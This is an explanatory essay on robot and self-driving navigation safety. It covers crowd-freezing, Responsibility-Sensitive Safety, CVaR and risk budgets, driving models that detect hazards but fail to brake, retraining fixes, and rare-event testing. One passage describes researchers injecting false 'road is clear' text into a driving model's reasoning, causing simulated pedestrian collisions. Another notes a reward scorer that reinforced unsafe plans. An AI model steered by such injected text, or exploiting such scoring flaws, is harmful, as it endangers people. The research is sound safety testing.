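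Better prediction alone does not stop a robot from freezing. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Even a robot that knew exactly where they would walk if it weren't there would find no gap between them, although they would let it through. As more people enter a fixed area, the best path that avoids all their predicted positions keeps getting worse. One robot in Trautman's experiments hit a wall while trying to go around a crowd.

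Trautman's planner therefore predicts the movements of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by

1 − a × exp(−d² / 2h²)

for each pair at each moment. Here d is the distance between them, h is roughly how close people come when passing, and a sets the strength of the effect. With a = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at 2h. Combinations with near-collisions become very improbable. In the most probable combination, everyone usually moves aside a little, and the robot follows its own part of it.

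Trautman rejects a simpler model in which people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, people also influence the robot. If someone keeps walking straight, the robot's new observations outweigh its expectation that they will move aside, and it goes round them.

Trautman tested the planner over 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. A version that also modelled people's likely destinations performed about as well as human remote operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing and sudden detours are therefore not a safe alternative to making progress. But overhead cameras tracked the crowd, so the experiment did not show how well the method works with a robot's own sensors.

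*Frozone* has the robot predict where pedestrians could trap it and steer away early, so it does not depend on people cooperating. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and according to the paper, denser crowds may require cooperation. If people are standing still, the robot may have to ask them to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier robots that used speech or touch to clear a path.

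### When stopping is also dangerous

Worst-case planning often makes a robot stop on the assumption that stopping is safe, which isn't always true. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that could get stuck on its planned route, but could also harm the victim by spending too long looking for another route. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a car surrounded by motorway traffic, where no action can guarantee that the other cars won't hit it.

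Suppose a car's sensors start to fail on a motorway. If it stops in its lane, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal collision, and if it drives slowly to the hard shoulder, the chance is 1 in 100,000. A fatal collision counts as a loss of 100,000. The worst case is the same for both actions, so worst-case planning gives no reason to prefer either. Expected loss favours the hard shoulder, at 1 compared with 100 for stopping, and so does CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes, at 100 compared with 10,000.

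But CVaR over the worst millionth of outcomes would be 100,000 for both, so too narrow a tail leads back to worst-case planning. A chance constraint of 1 in a million would rule out both actions and leave the car with no plan. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) avoids this kind of problem in a planner for driving among other cars. The planner may break its safety constraint but incurs a penalty proportional to the violation, so it can still find the least bad option.

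### Ways to keep moving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses assumed limits on other people's behaviour instead of probabilities. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum gap to the car in front is

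d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. With both cars at 50 km/h, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 13.6 metres.

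The proof of safety is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car makes a "proper response": after the response time, it brakes at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the assumptions hold, it therefore can't hit the car in front. The car works out its response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation fast in heavy traffic.

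Hasuo (2022) emphasises this link between assumptions and guarantees in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, where it is a mathematical theorem that following the rules prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof built with theorem-proving software, but only for movement along the lane, not sideways.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B, here 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 10, the rear car needs a gap of 16 metres and may crash. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, it needs 25.7 metres, and other drivers will keep filling the gap. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that regulators should set these values, because they determine how much safety a car gives up for normal traffic flow.

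Backup manoeuvres extend the idea of a proper response. The robot takes its next step only if it will still have a safe fallback afterwards, like the planners described earlier that prepare for hidden pedestrians.

Limits on caution let the safety margin shrink as the robot learns more. *When to Probe and When to Act* adds

κ(1/β − 1)

to the required margin, where β is the robot's confidence in its beliefs and κ is a constant. The addition equals 4κ at a confidence of 0.2 and falls to zero at 1. A car might edge forward to see whether another driver yields, then go once it is confident. *DiffCVaR* (2026) similarly adjusts the robot's risk tolerance during operation, because fixed levels can make robots too cautious in dense, fast-changing traffic.

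A risk budget limits the chance of failure over a whole trip and lets the planner divide that risk unevenly between steps. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, even if the failures are related. Suppose a robot may take a total risk of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps. With an equal share of 1 in 10 million per step, it would freeze at a narrow gap that carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. With a shared budget, it could use half there and leave the rest for the other steps. It should still minimise its total risk, or it may use up the budget on shortcuts.

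| Remedy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction models | People make some room, and the robot notices in time if they don't | Someone is distracted, or the robot is moving too fast to change course |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Others stay within the stated bounds, and the car detects them correctly | Someone brakes harder than the bound, or the car misses an obstacle |
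| Backup manoeuvres | A safe fallback exists at every point | Stopping is dangerous, or something blocks the escape route |
| Limits on caution | The robot's confidence matches its knowledge | The robot is confidently wrong |
| Risk budgets | The probability at each step is right | The estimates leave out a hazard |

A robot can combine several of these methods. An interaction model suits a slow robot in a corridor, which has time to see whether people move. A car in traffic would travel too far while it waited to see, so it also needs a bound or a backup.

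### When the tail probabilities are wrong

Designers can calculate the limit of the extra protection CVaR provides. Suppose a planner models a pedestrian's sideways position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A sudden move of 1.5 metres into the car's path then has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 actually makes that move, the model underestimates its probability by a factor of about 3,500. CVaR over the worst 1% multiplies the weight of this danger by only 100, which leaves it with about one thirty-fifth of the weight it would have in a correct expected loss. *DiffCVaR* makes a related criticism of fast CVaR formulas that assume a single bell curve, because they can't represent a person who might do one of several different things.

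If the model gives a hazard zero probability, CVaR gives it no weight, because CVaR only scales up the probabilities the model assigns to the worst outcomes. Importance sampling and risk budgets have the same limitation. RSS doesn't need a probability, but whoever chooses its bounds has to judge how often people will exceed them.

Planners can check their safety margins against recorded behavior. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) estimates how much clearance each possible path would leave in bad predicted futures, then calibrates the whole calculation against what other road users did. But this method, a form of conformal prediction, needs thousands of held-back examples to guarantee a very low error rate.

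Another option is to plan for every distribution close to the observed data. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) does this for obstacle avoidance by adding σ/ε to a CVaR constraint, where σ is how much error it allows for in the distribution and ε is the permitted chance of breaking the constraint. If σ is equivalent to 1 centimetre of distance, the extra margin is 1 metre when ε is 1%, but 100 metres when ε is 1 in 10,000, which would make a robot freeze on almost any street.

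Reducing the possible harm makes an error in estimating its probability matter less. Suppose driving slowly on route A adds a loss of 1 but cuts the loss in a disaster from 100,000 to 10,000. Route A would then have a lower expected loss than route B until the true chance of disaster reached 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times the estimate. At full speed, a true chance 20% above the estimate was enough to reverse the choice.

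## Training a robot to act on hazards it seldom meets

A planner that works from explicit probabilities and losses will brake for an unlikely hazard if the possible loss is severe enough. A vision-language-action model usually makes no such calculation. It learns from recordings how to turn a scene into a path, and very few recordings include an emergency stop. Tests published in late 2026 suggest that some of these models recognise hazards much better than they respond to them. In this recognition-action gap, a model registers a hazard internally or in its stated reasoning but does not change its plan enough.

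### An obstacle two seconds away

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with pairs of scenes that were identical except for a hazard in one. They took 4,273 real driving scenes in which the car was moving at 5 to 40 km/h and calculated where its front bumper would be up to two seconds later. They then inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car at that position. Their software kept the object consistent across camera views and earlier frames, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A standard object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, so they were not hard to see.

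Each model planned one path for the original scene and one for the edited scene, and the researchers scored both against the inserted object. The first path shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the hazard, so the difference between the two scores is the effect of seeing it. A plan counted as safe if it caused no collision and, where the researchers had a map, stayed on the road.

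Four of the models were vision-language-action models. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, were world-action models, which build on a network trained to generate video. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when the model could see an object two seconds away.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
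| Alpamayo 2 | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 17 metres in two seconds. It can stop within that distance by braking at 2.1 metres per second squared, about a quarter of its maximum braking on a dry road. Even so, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe with a standing pedestrian, the case it handled best. The last four models hardly reacted. In 34.9% of pairs with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's two paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

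The two Alpamayo results are based on driving data from NVIDIA, which developed the models, and the other results are based on a public dataset called NAVSIM. The Alpamayo models also reacted more than the others on NAVSIM, although they weren't trained with its camera setup.

Three of the models also failed on unedited images, so artificial-looking pedestrians do not explain these failures. Theodoridis and colleagues gave these models 308 images with a real stationary car ahead and changed only the recorded speed of the model's own car. With 1.5 seconds of warning, braking at 3 metres per second squared would always have been enough, but at most 1% of plans were safe.

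Only the Alpamayo models consistently write out their reasoning before planning. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the reasoning usually changed to an instruction to slow or stop and mentioned the pedestrian, but most plans still led to a collision. When they inserted a car, the reasoning was often wrong. It described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2.

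Theodoridis and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately. When an object was two seconds away, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. Alpamayo 2's share changed by less than 3 points.

### Better ordinary driving, weaker reactions

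Developers train these models in stages. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the paths of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own paths and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. ReCogDrive and SimWAM each have a released version from both stages, so Theodoridis and colleagues could compare the versions in scenes below 20 km/h with the object two seconds away.

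| Version | Ordinary driving score, out of 100 | Gain with standing pedestrian | Gain with stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, first driving stage | 84.1 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation | 86.5 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement | 90.8 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation | 90.3 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement | 91.9 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

Ordinary driving improved at every stage while reactions to the hazard weakened. The largest drop may have another cause, because the component that outputs ReCogDrive's path also changed between the first two stages. But the pattern is what one would expect from a model trained more and more on scenes where braking hard is wrong. A developer who releases the version with the highest score on ordinary driving could release the one least likely to brake in an emergency.

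### The influence of past speed

An unsafe plan can have three causes. The network may not have detected the hazard, the part that generates paths may be unable to produce hard braking, or the network may contain information about the hazard that has too little influence on the path. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in Alpamayo 1.5, using pairs of simulated scenes with and without a stationary obstacle.

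They first trained a simple classifier to detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images. It achieved an AUC of 0.998, meaning it would rank a random scene with an obstacle above a random empty one 99.8% of the time. The representation therefore contained information about the obstacle, but 58.1% of the model's plans entered the ground the obstacle covered. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most plans did include braking almost to a stop, but too late. As with attention weights, finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

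Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time to see which determined the plan. In 120 recorded clips, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. In another 120 clips, which showed roadworks, dense crowds and other unusual events, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

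Ordinary driving data encourage this dependence on speed. A car usually travels at close to its present speed for the next few seconds, so a network can imitate most recordings well by extrapolating. Extrapolation fails in few recordings because human drivers slow down early for a stopped car. Using a strict filter, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in the widely used nuScenes dataset in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

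The failure persisted when the model could observe the result and plan again. Cercola and colleagues tested this in 24 reconstructed scenes by placing a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead. About four in five runs had a frontal collision, compared with about one in four without the vehicle. Yet at the points where the model replanned, braking at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to avoid hitting the vehicle.

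### When words do change the plan

*VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber, found that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning had more influence. On an empty simulated road, they replaced the reasoning with text about a car ahead. This shortened each plan by only about 0.4 metres over two seconds, but the effect built up as the model kept replanning. After 5.9 seconds, the model's car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have.

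They also injected text falsely saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car. The text evidently mattered most when the visual evidence was weak. Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator, which may have made its vision less reliable and exaggerated the effect.

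In another model, ORION, text changed the plan for reasons unrelated to what the text meant. Nguyen and colleagues replaced ORION's reasoning with the word "depicts", repeated many times. This shortened ORION's plans about twice as much as replacing it with a coherent passage that had accompanied real braking.

Making a model follow its own reasoning more closely might not solve the problem, because the reasoning can miss real hazards or invent false ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban road. Its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When they injected an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

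### Adjusting the path as the model generates it

Alpamayo 1.5 produces each path by flow matching, which starts from random noise and adjusts it in small steps until it forms a plausible path. Cercola and colleagues left the trained network alone and added a second adjustment at each step:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v(x_k) − η_k ∇E(x_k).

Here x_k is the unfinished path, Δt is the step size and v is the network's own adjustment. E is a penalty for unsafe paths, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η_k sets how strongly the correction pushes the other way. The penalty grows when the path continues beyond a safe stopping distance,

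d_safe = max(d − ℓ − L − b, 1 metre),

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half its length, L allows for the front of the robot's own car and b is a buffer. The correction adds about 4 milliseconds to a planning step of 2.3 seconds.

When the simulator supplied the exact position and size of the obstacle, the share of plans entering its footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was 8 metres away, where a car or lorry left too little room to stop. In another 24 simulated runs, the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, and the correction reduced collisions from 13 to none. The path generator could therefore brake, so weak influence is the best remaining explanation of the original failure.

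A real car has to estimate where the obstacle is and decide whether to apply the correction. Cercola and colleagues trained small networks to do both from the model's visual representation. On simulated sites not used to train these networks, the share of plans entering the footprint fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. With exact positions, it fell to 6.0%. The correction did not reduce progress in empty scenes, but the test included only 12 of them.

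False activations are the main obstacle to using this on a road. In a separate test, a visual trigger detected 71% of the cases that called for a response but also activated in 11% of normal ones. Adding the model's written reasoning as a second trigger raised these figures to 87% and 18%. The first version was therefore about 6.5 times as likely to activate when a response was called for as in a normal case, and the second about 4.8 times. Under the illustrative costs given earlier, an activation of either version would justify looking longer but not slowing down.

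The networks also failed when Cercola and colleagues moved them to a simulator whose images looked different. After retraining there, the networks detected vehicles again but had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead. A car that relied on them might stop repeatedly in moving traffic.

### Why reinforcement learning stalls

Engineers would prefer a model that brakes without outside correction. An obvious approach is to add hazardous scenes to reinforcement learning and let the model discover that braking scores better. ReCogDrive's developers used a version of GRPO, a method that generates a group of plans for each scene and scores each one. If plan i scores r_i, its training signal is

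(r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Plans that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all the plans score the same because they all hit the pedestrian, the model learns nothing from that scene.

Theodoridis and colleagues checked how often this would happen, using 300 hazardous scenes and the version of ReCogDrive that had finished imitation learning. Even with 32 plans per scene, four times the number its developers used, the plans differed in score in only 26.3% of groups. Only 1.3% of groups contained a safe plan that training would have reinforced. For stationary cars, no group showed any difference in score.

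In many of the other groups, training would have reinforced a dangerous plan. The scoring software simulates a car following each path, and the simulated car sometimes missed or only grazed a pedestrian even when the planned path went through that person.

Generating more plans raises the chance of finding a safe one only slowly. If a model produces a safe plan once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 has about a 3% chance of containing one, and a 50% chance would require almost 700 plans. The model might learn more from each scene if the reward gave partial credit for a slower impact, but Theodoridis and colleagues did not test such a reward.

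### Showing the model how to brake

They instead gave the model examples to imitate. For 1,957 scenes from the training part of NAVSIM, they inserted the same three kinds of object and constructed a path that a braking car could have followed. The recorded driver had not reacted, since the object was not there, so they kept the driver's route and changed only the speed along it. The target path stops 1 metre short of the object. From a starting speed v, with Δs metres to the stopping point, the car brakes at

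a = min(v² / (2Δs), 8 metres per second squared).

At 30 km/h with an object two seconds away, the target is gentle braking at 2.2 metres per second squared. With one second of warning, the target rises to 4.7. With half a second, it reaches the formula's limit of 8, and the car still hits the object at about 6 km/h. Such examples were kept because slowing as much as possible is still worth learning.

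If every inserted object had called for braking, the model could have learned to brake whenever an object looked slightly unnatural. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore made a harmless look-alike for each hazardous scene, with the same pedestrian or car moved 4 metres to the side and at least 1 metre clear of the driver's route. In these scenes, the model's target was the path the driver had actually taken. The training set contained equal numbers of hazardous scenes, harmless look-alikes and ordinary recordings, 11,742 of each.

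Retraining changed only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path and took just 276 updates. The vision-language part stayed frozen. The table compares the model before and after retraining.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans with inserted hazards, in points | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Ordinary driving score, out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Gain in safe plans with inserted animals, in points | +0.1 | +28.1 |
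| Safe plans with a real stationary car ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |

The animals were camels, horses, cows, deer and sheep, none of which appeared in the training scenes. The retrained model kept about two thirds of its improvement on them. This is encouraging, because people who practised on frequent probe trials mostly improved only on targets like those in the probes. The vision-language part was frozen, so it must already have encoded something close to "the path ahead is blocked", whatever the obstacle, and the training only had to connect that information to the brakes.

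More than half of the retrained model's plans in the main test were still unsafe. The collision was unavoidable even with full braking in only about 5% of those scenes, so most of the failures could have been avoided.

Theodoridis and colleagues also checked whether the retrained model overreacted. In 0.9% of the original test scenes, with no inserted hazard, it planned to travel a distance at least 20% shorter than before, though it never braked harder than 4.5 metres per second squared. If each scene represented ten seconds of driving, that would be about three extra slowdowns an hour. The retraining is probably most likely to cause needless stops when a pedestrian is standing harmlessly at the kerb, but this check used ordinary scenes and so does not show how often the model would brake in that situation.

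All these scores come from open-loop tests, in which the model makes one plan and the software scores it without letting the car move. Such a test can be too harsh, because a model that starts braking weakly might brake harder a moment later. It can also miss problems, because a needless slowdown in traffic changes what the car sees next and could lead to another.

### Mining recordings for rare events

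Unlike edited scenes, a fleet's recordings contain hazards that really happened, but someone has to find them. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the recordings of the driverless-car company Motional. A vision-language model rated clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty, and people reviewed those rated 5 or higher, confirming about 82% of them. The result is 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. To qualify, an unusual event had to change what the car did, for example by making it brake or move over.

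Each annotated clip also comes with other actions the car could have taken, each labeled safe, unsafe, or suboptimal. Suboptimal actions include those that needlessly give up progress. A vision-language model proposes the labels and people check them. The labels supply information that ordinary imitation usually lacks. According to *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026), a recording of good driving seldom shows which similar paths would have been dangerous.

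Huang and colleagues trained several versions of one planner on the same clips, with and without labels about the scene, the decision and its alternatives. Adding all three kinds of label raised an overall planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100. Adding labels about alternatives to labels about the decision raised the score by about 1 point. In a related version, having the model write out its reasoning while driving increased the time per plan from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds and did not improve the score.

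The selection rule could encourage overreaction. It excludes clips in which the car rightly drove past a pedestrian or traffic cone, so the network is trained on unusual things mainly when they call for a response. A developer could correct this by also collecting clips in which something similar appeared and the car safely carried on. The "suboptimal" label also helps, because it marks some cautious actions as mistakes. The rule also leaves out hazards that the car failed to notice.

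The score does not measure overreaction separately, and half of it can depend on similarity to the recorded car's behavior. Roadworks also make up a large share of the clips. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of the training data, the score fell to 68.1, but the limit also left fewer clips to train on, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

### Adding descriptions of danger

A developer can also add information about hazards to existing recordings. *HERMES*, by Tang, You and colleagues (2026), uses a vision-language model to describe the dangers in each scene, rate the risk as low, medium or high, and suggest a response. People checked the descriptions used for training. A smaller planner then receives the descriptions along with the camera images and the car's recent motion.

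On Waymo's dataset of difficult driving scenes, this planner scored 7.39 on a measure based on human ratings, while the best of four other systems scored 7.17. In a separate comparison, removing the descriptions lowered its score from 6.81 to 6.21, and removing the car's recent motion lowered it further, to 5.51. A planner needs the car's speed as an input, so withholding it cannot be the remedy for the dependence on speed.

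The vision-language model is instructed to look for rare dangers in every scene, so it may report some that are not there and cause the car to overreact. Nobody would check its descriptions on the road. Tang and colleagues therefore multiply the planning advice by 0.3 before adding it to the planner's own representation, so that it adjusts the plan without dominating it. They used the same value throughout, so the results do not show whether 0.3 is the right compromise, and they did not test the system with the car able to move. Harmless scenes that resemble dangerous ones, labeled "low risk", would help reduce overreaction. A developer could also count how often scenes rated "high risk" led to a real conflict, and reduce the weight of the advice if they rarely did.

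### Making rare examples count for more

Reweighting leaves the recordings as they are and multiplies the training error on rare examples. If a share s of examples is rare and each gets a weight w, they make up

ws / (ws + 1 − s)

of the total. Braking hard in 2% of frames would count for 23% of the training with a weight of 15. A hazard found in 1 of 100,000 scenes would still count for only 0.015%. Raising that to a third, the share of hazardous scenes in ReCogDrive's retraining, would take a weight of 50,000, and the network might then memorise the few examples it had. Reweighting therefore suits actions that are uncommon but well recorded.

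In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used weights of up to 15 for braking and for pulling away. They rescaled the weights to average 1, because otherwise the network would also take larger steps in training. They also trained the network to predict the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. With this combination, the car overshot the line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

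If red and green lights are equally common, the change adds 1.4 false stops for each overshoot it avoids. It is then worthwhile if an overshoot is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false stop. The second task may cause most of the false stops, since on its own it raised them to 4.0%. Giving extra weight to pulling away as well as braking probably helped, because it also raised the penalty for failing to go. Green lights are natural look-alikes for red ones, and recordings contain plenty of them.

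*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compared six ways of weighting training examples by how critical they were. All six greatly reduced collisions and other serious failures compared with weighting every example equally. Weighting individual moments was better for quick reactions and comfort, while weighting whole scenarios was better for long-range planning and reaching the goal.

### Simulating the hazard

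Simulation can supply hazards that no fleet has recorded. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) built editable 3D models of real driving scenes, then moved one vehicle onto a collision course or left it stationary in the way. For each threat, the software computed a path that avoids the crash by braking or steering. They retrained two planners on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, then tested the planners in a separate simulator that let the car move.

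The collision rate of a planner called SparseDrive fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other planner, UniAD, improved considerably in open-loop tests but only slightly in tests where the car could move. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of path shapes, and the researchers had added evasive ones, which may explain part of the difference between the planners. The 28.2% may also be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the version of SparseDrive that did best when the car could move, which came after the second of five rounds of training.

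The moved vehicle is a threat in all 100 simulated scenes, with no matching scenes in which it is harmless. Theocharous and colleagues use image-repair software to remove visible flaws, but a planner could learn to brake for any that remain, because they coincide with danger. Rendering a harmless version of each scene with the same software would remove that cue, as it did in ReCogDrive's retraining. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that methods that search for the scenes most likely to cause a crash can bias training towards the worst case, which may add to the problem.

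### Restoring the true base rate

Look-alikes teach a network which details matter, but not how rare hazards are. Its probabilities still reflect the base rate in its training data, which may be thousands of times too high. If the hazardous share was π′ in training and is π on the road, an engineer can correct the odds by Bayes' rule:

true odds = network's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)].

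Suppose a third of the training scenes were hazardous, compared with 1 in 100,000 on the road. If the network outputs a 99% chance of danger, the chance after correcting for this difference is about 1 in 500. The earlier illustrative thresholds of 11 to 1 for slowing slightly and 3,000 to 1 for braking hard correspond to uncorrected outputs of about 85% and 99.93%. If a developer left the braking threshold at 50%, the car would brake hard for almost anything unusual.

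The formula is exact only if training changed nothing except how common hazards were. Discarding harmless scenes at random meets this condition, but adding synthetic hazards that look different from real ones does not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested a method that creates rare examples by blending existing ones, and found that the formula slightly raised the average error in the probabilities, from 0.090 to 0.096. Adjusting the outputs against held-out data did correct the probabilities. The study used decision trees, not driving networks, but inserted pedestrians and re-rendered vehicles break the same assumption.

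The adjustment also fails when harmless look-alikes are more or less common on the road than in training. In ReCogDrive's training mix, a third of the scenes had a harmless object drawn in near the route, and the share on a real street could be much higher or lower. More generally, *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that many different adjustments would match a given base rate. The right one depends on how the road differs from the training data.

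The most direct check is to collect real scenes that the network scores at about 99% and see whether roughly 1 in 500 contains a hazard. Estimating that share to within about 25% of its true value would require about 16 real hazards, and therefore about 8,000 flagged scenes. Reviewing those scenes is far less work than reviewing all the driving they came from, but it would not detect hazards that the network scored low.

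If a driving model outputs only a path, engineers have no probability to correct. The share of hazardous scenes in its training data still affects how readily it brakes, but engineers can change this only by retraining the model with a different mix of scenes. Adding a separate hazard score, as Cercola and colleagues did to trigger their correction, would give engineers a threshold they could adjust without retraining the model.

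## Testing responses to events too rare to wait for

Edited scenes and simulated hazards can show whether training changed a robot's response, but not how often the robot will fail on real streets, where hazards occur without warning and at their natural rate. The obvious way to measure that is to drive the robot there and count its failures.

### What road miles can establish

After a fleet drives n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate per mile is about 3/n. The fleet must therefore drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that the fleet would need 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5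 years to cover that distance.

A run without deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to cause about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on that measure.

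These formulas don't account for what an assessor believed before the driving began. Bayesian methods do, which can help or hurt. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example with 43 deaths in which a deliberately cautious Bayesian method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods, because it avoided their hidden optimistic assumptions.

After a software change, a fleet's earlier mileage may no longer show how safe it is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* raises this doubt about a change to a single line of planning code. The doubt is greater for a neural network, since 276 training updates were enough to transform ReCogDrive's braking. Ruling out even a tenfold worsening, from one death per 100 million miles to ten, would take about 30 million more miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would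 need well over a year to drive that far, and by then the developer would probably have changed the software again.

Miles driven with an earlier software version can still count as evidence about a new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes statistical methods for carrying that evidence over if the assessor has grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. Those grounds must come from something other than the earlier miles, usually testing.

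Road driving measures overreaction much faster than it measures misses. The illustrative requirement for a city car allowed one needless hard stop per 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours without such a stop would demonstrate that the car meets it. The requirement also allowed one miss in 10,000 encounters with a child running into the road. Demonstrating that takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 30 million hours of driving at one encounter per 1,000 hours.

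### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

A simulator can run faster than real time on thousands of processors, but ordinary random runs are still inefficient. If a crash has probability p per run, estimating p with a relative error of ε takes about

N = 1 / (pε²)

runs. For a probability of one in a million and a 10% error, N is 100 million. Those runs would contain about 100 crashes, and a count of 100 typically varies by its square root, 10.

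Rare-event simulation reduces this number with importance sampling, the method that helped a planner drive among pedestrians on a university plaza. A tester builds a model of ordinary traffic that assigns a probability to every situation it can produce. The simulator then draws dangerous situations more often than they would occur in the model, and the tester gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate.

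Suppose a close cut-in happens in 1 run in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those runs. The crash probability is then one in a million. If the simulator puts a close cut-in into half its runs, each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,900 runs the car would crash about 95 times, so the estimated crash probability would be 95 × 0.00002 / 1,900, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, but with about one fifty-thousandth as many runs.

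This efficiency depends on the tester knowing which situations cause crashes. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash in one in a million runs of ordinary traffic, so that the true crash probability is two in a million. The 950 runs without a cut-in have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the fault. The tester would almost always report half the true figure, with a misleadingly small error bar. If the fault did appear, the estimate would be about 500 times too high. The method is statistically unbiased because its estimates would average to the true figure over many repetitions of the whole test, but the tester gets only one estimate.

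An ideal simulator would generate only crashes, in proportion to how likely each is, and a single run would give the exact crash probability. But building it would require already knowing that probability, as Sarkar and Czarnecki explain in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). Practical methods approximate it in rounds. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) repeatedly simulated a batch of highway scenes, kept the few most dangerous, and shifted the sampling towards similar traffic. They modelled the traffic's behaviour on highway recordings and rendered camera images of the simulated scenes, so they could test a complete driving network. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

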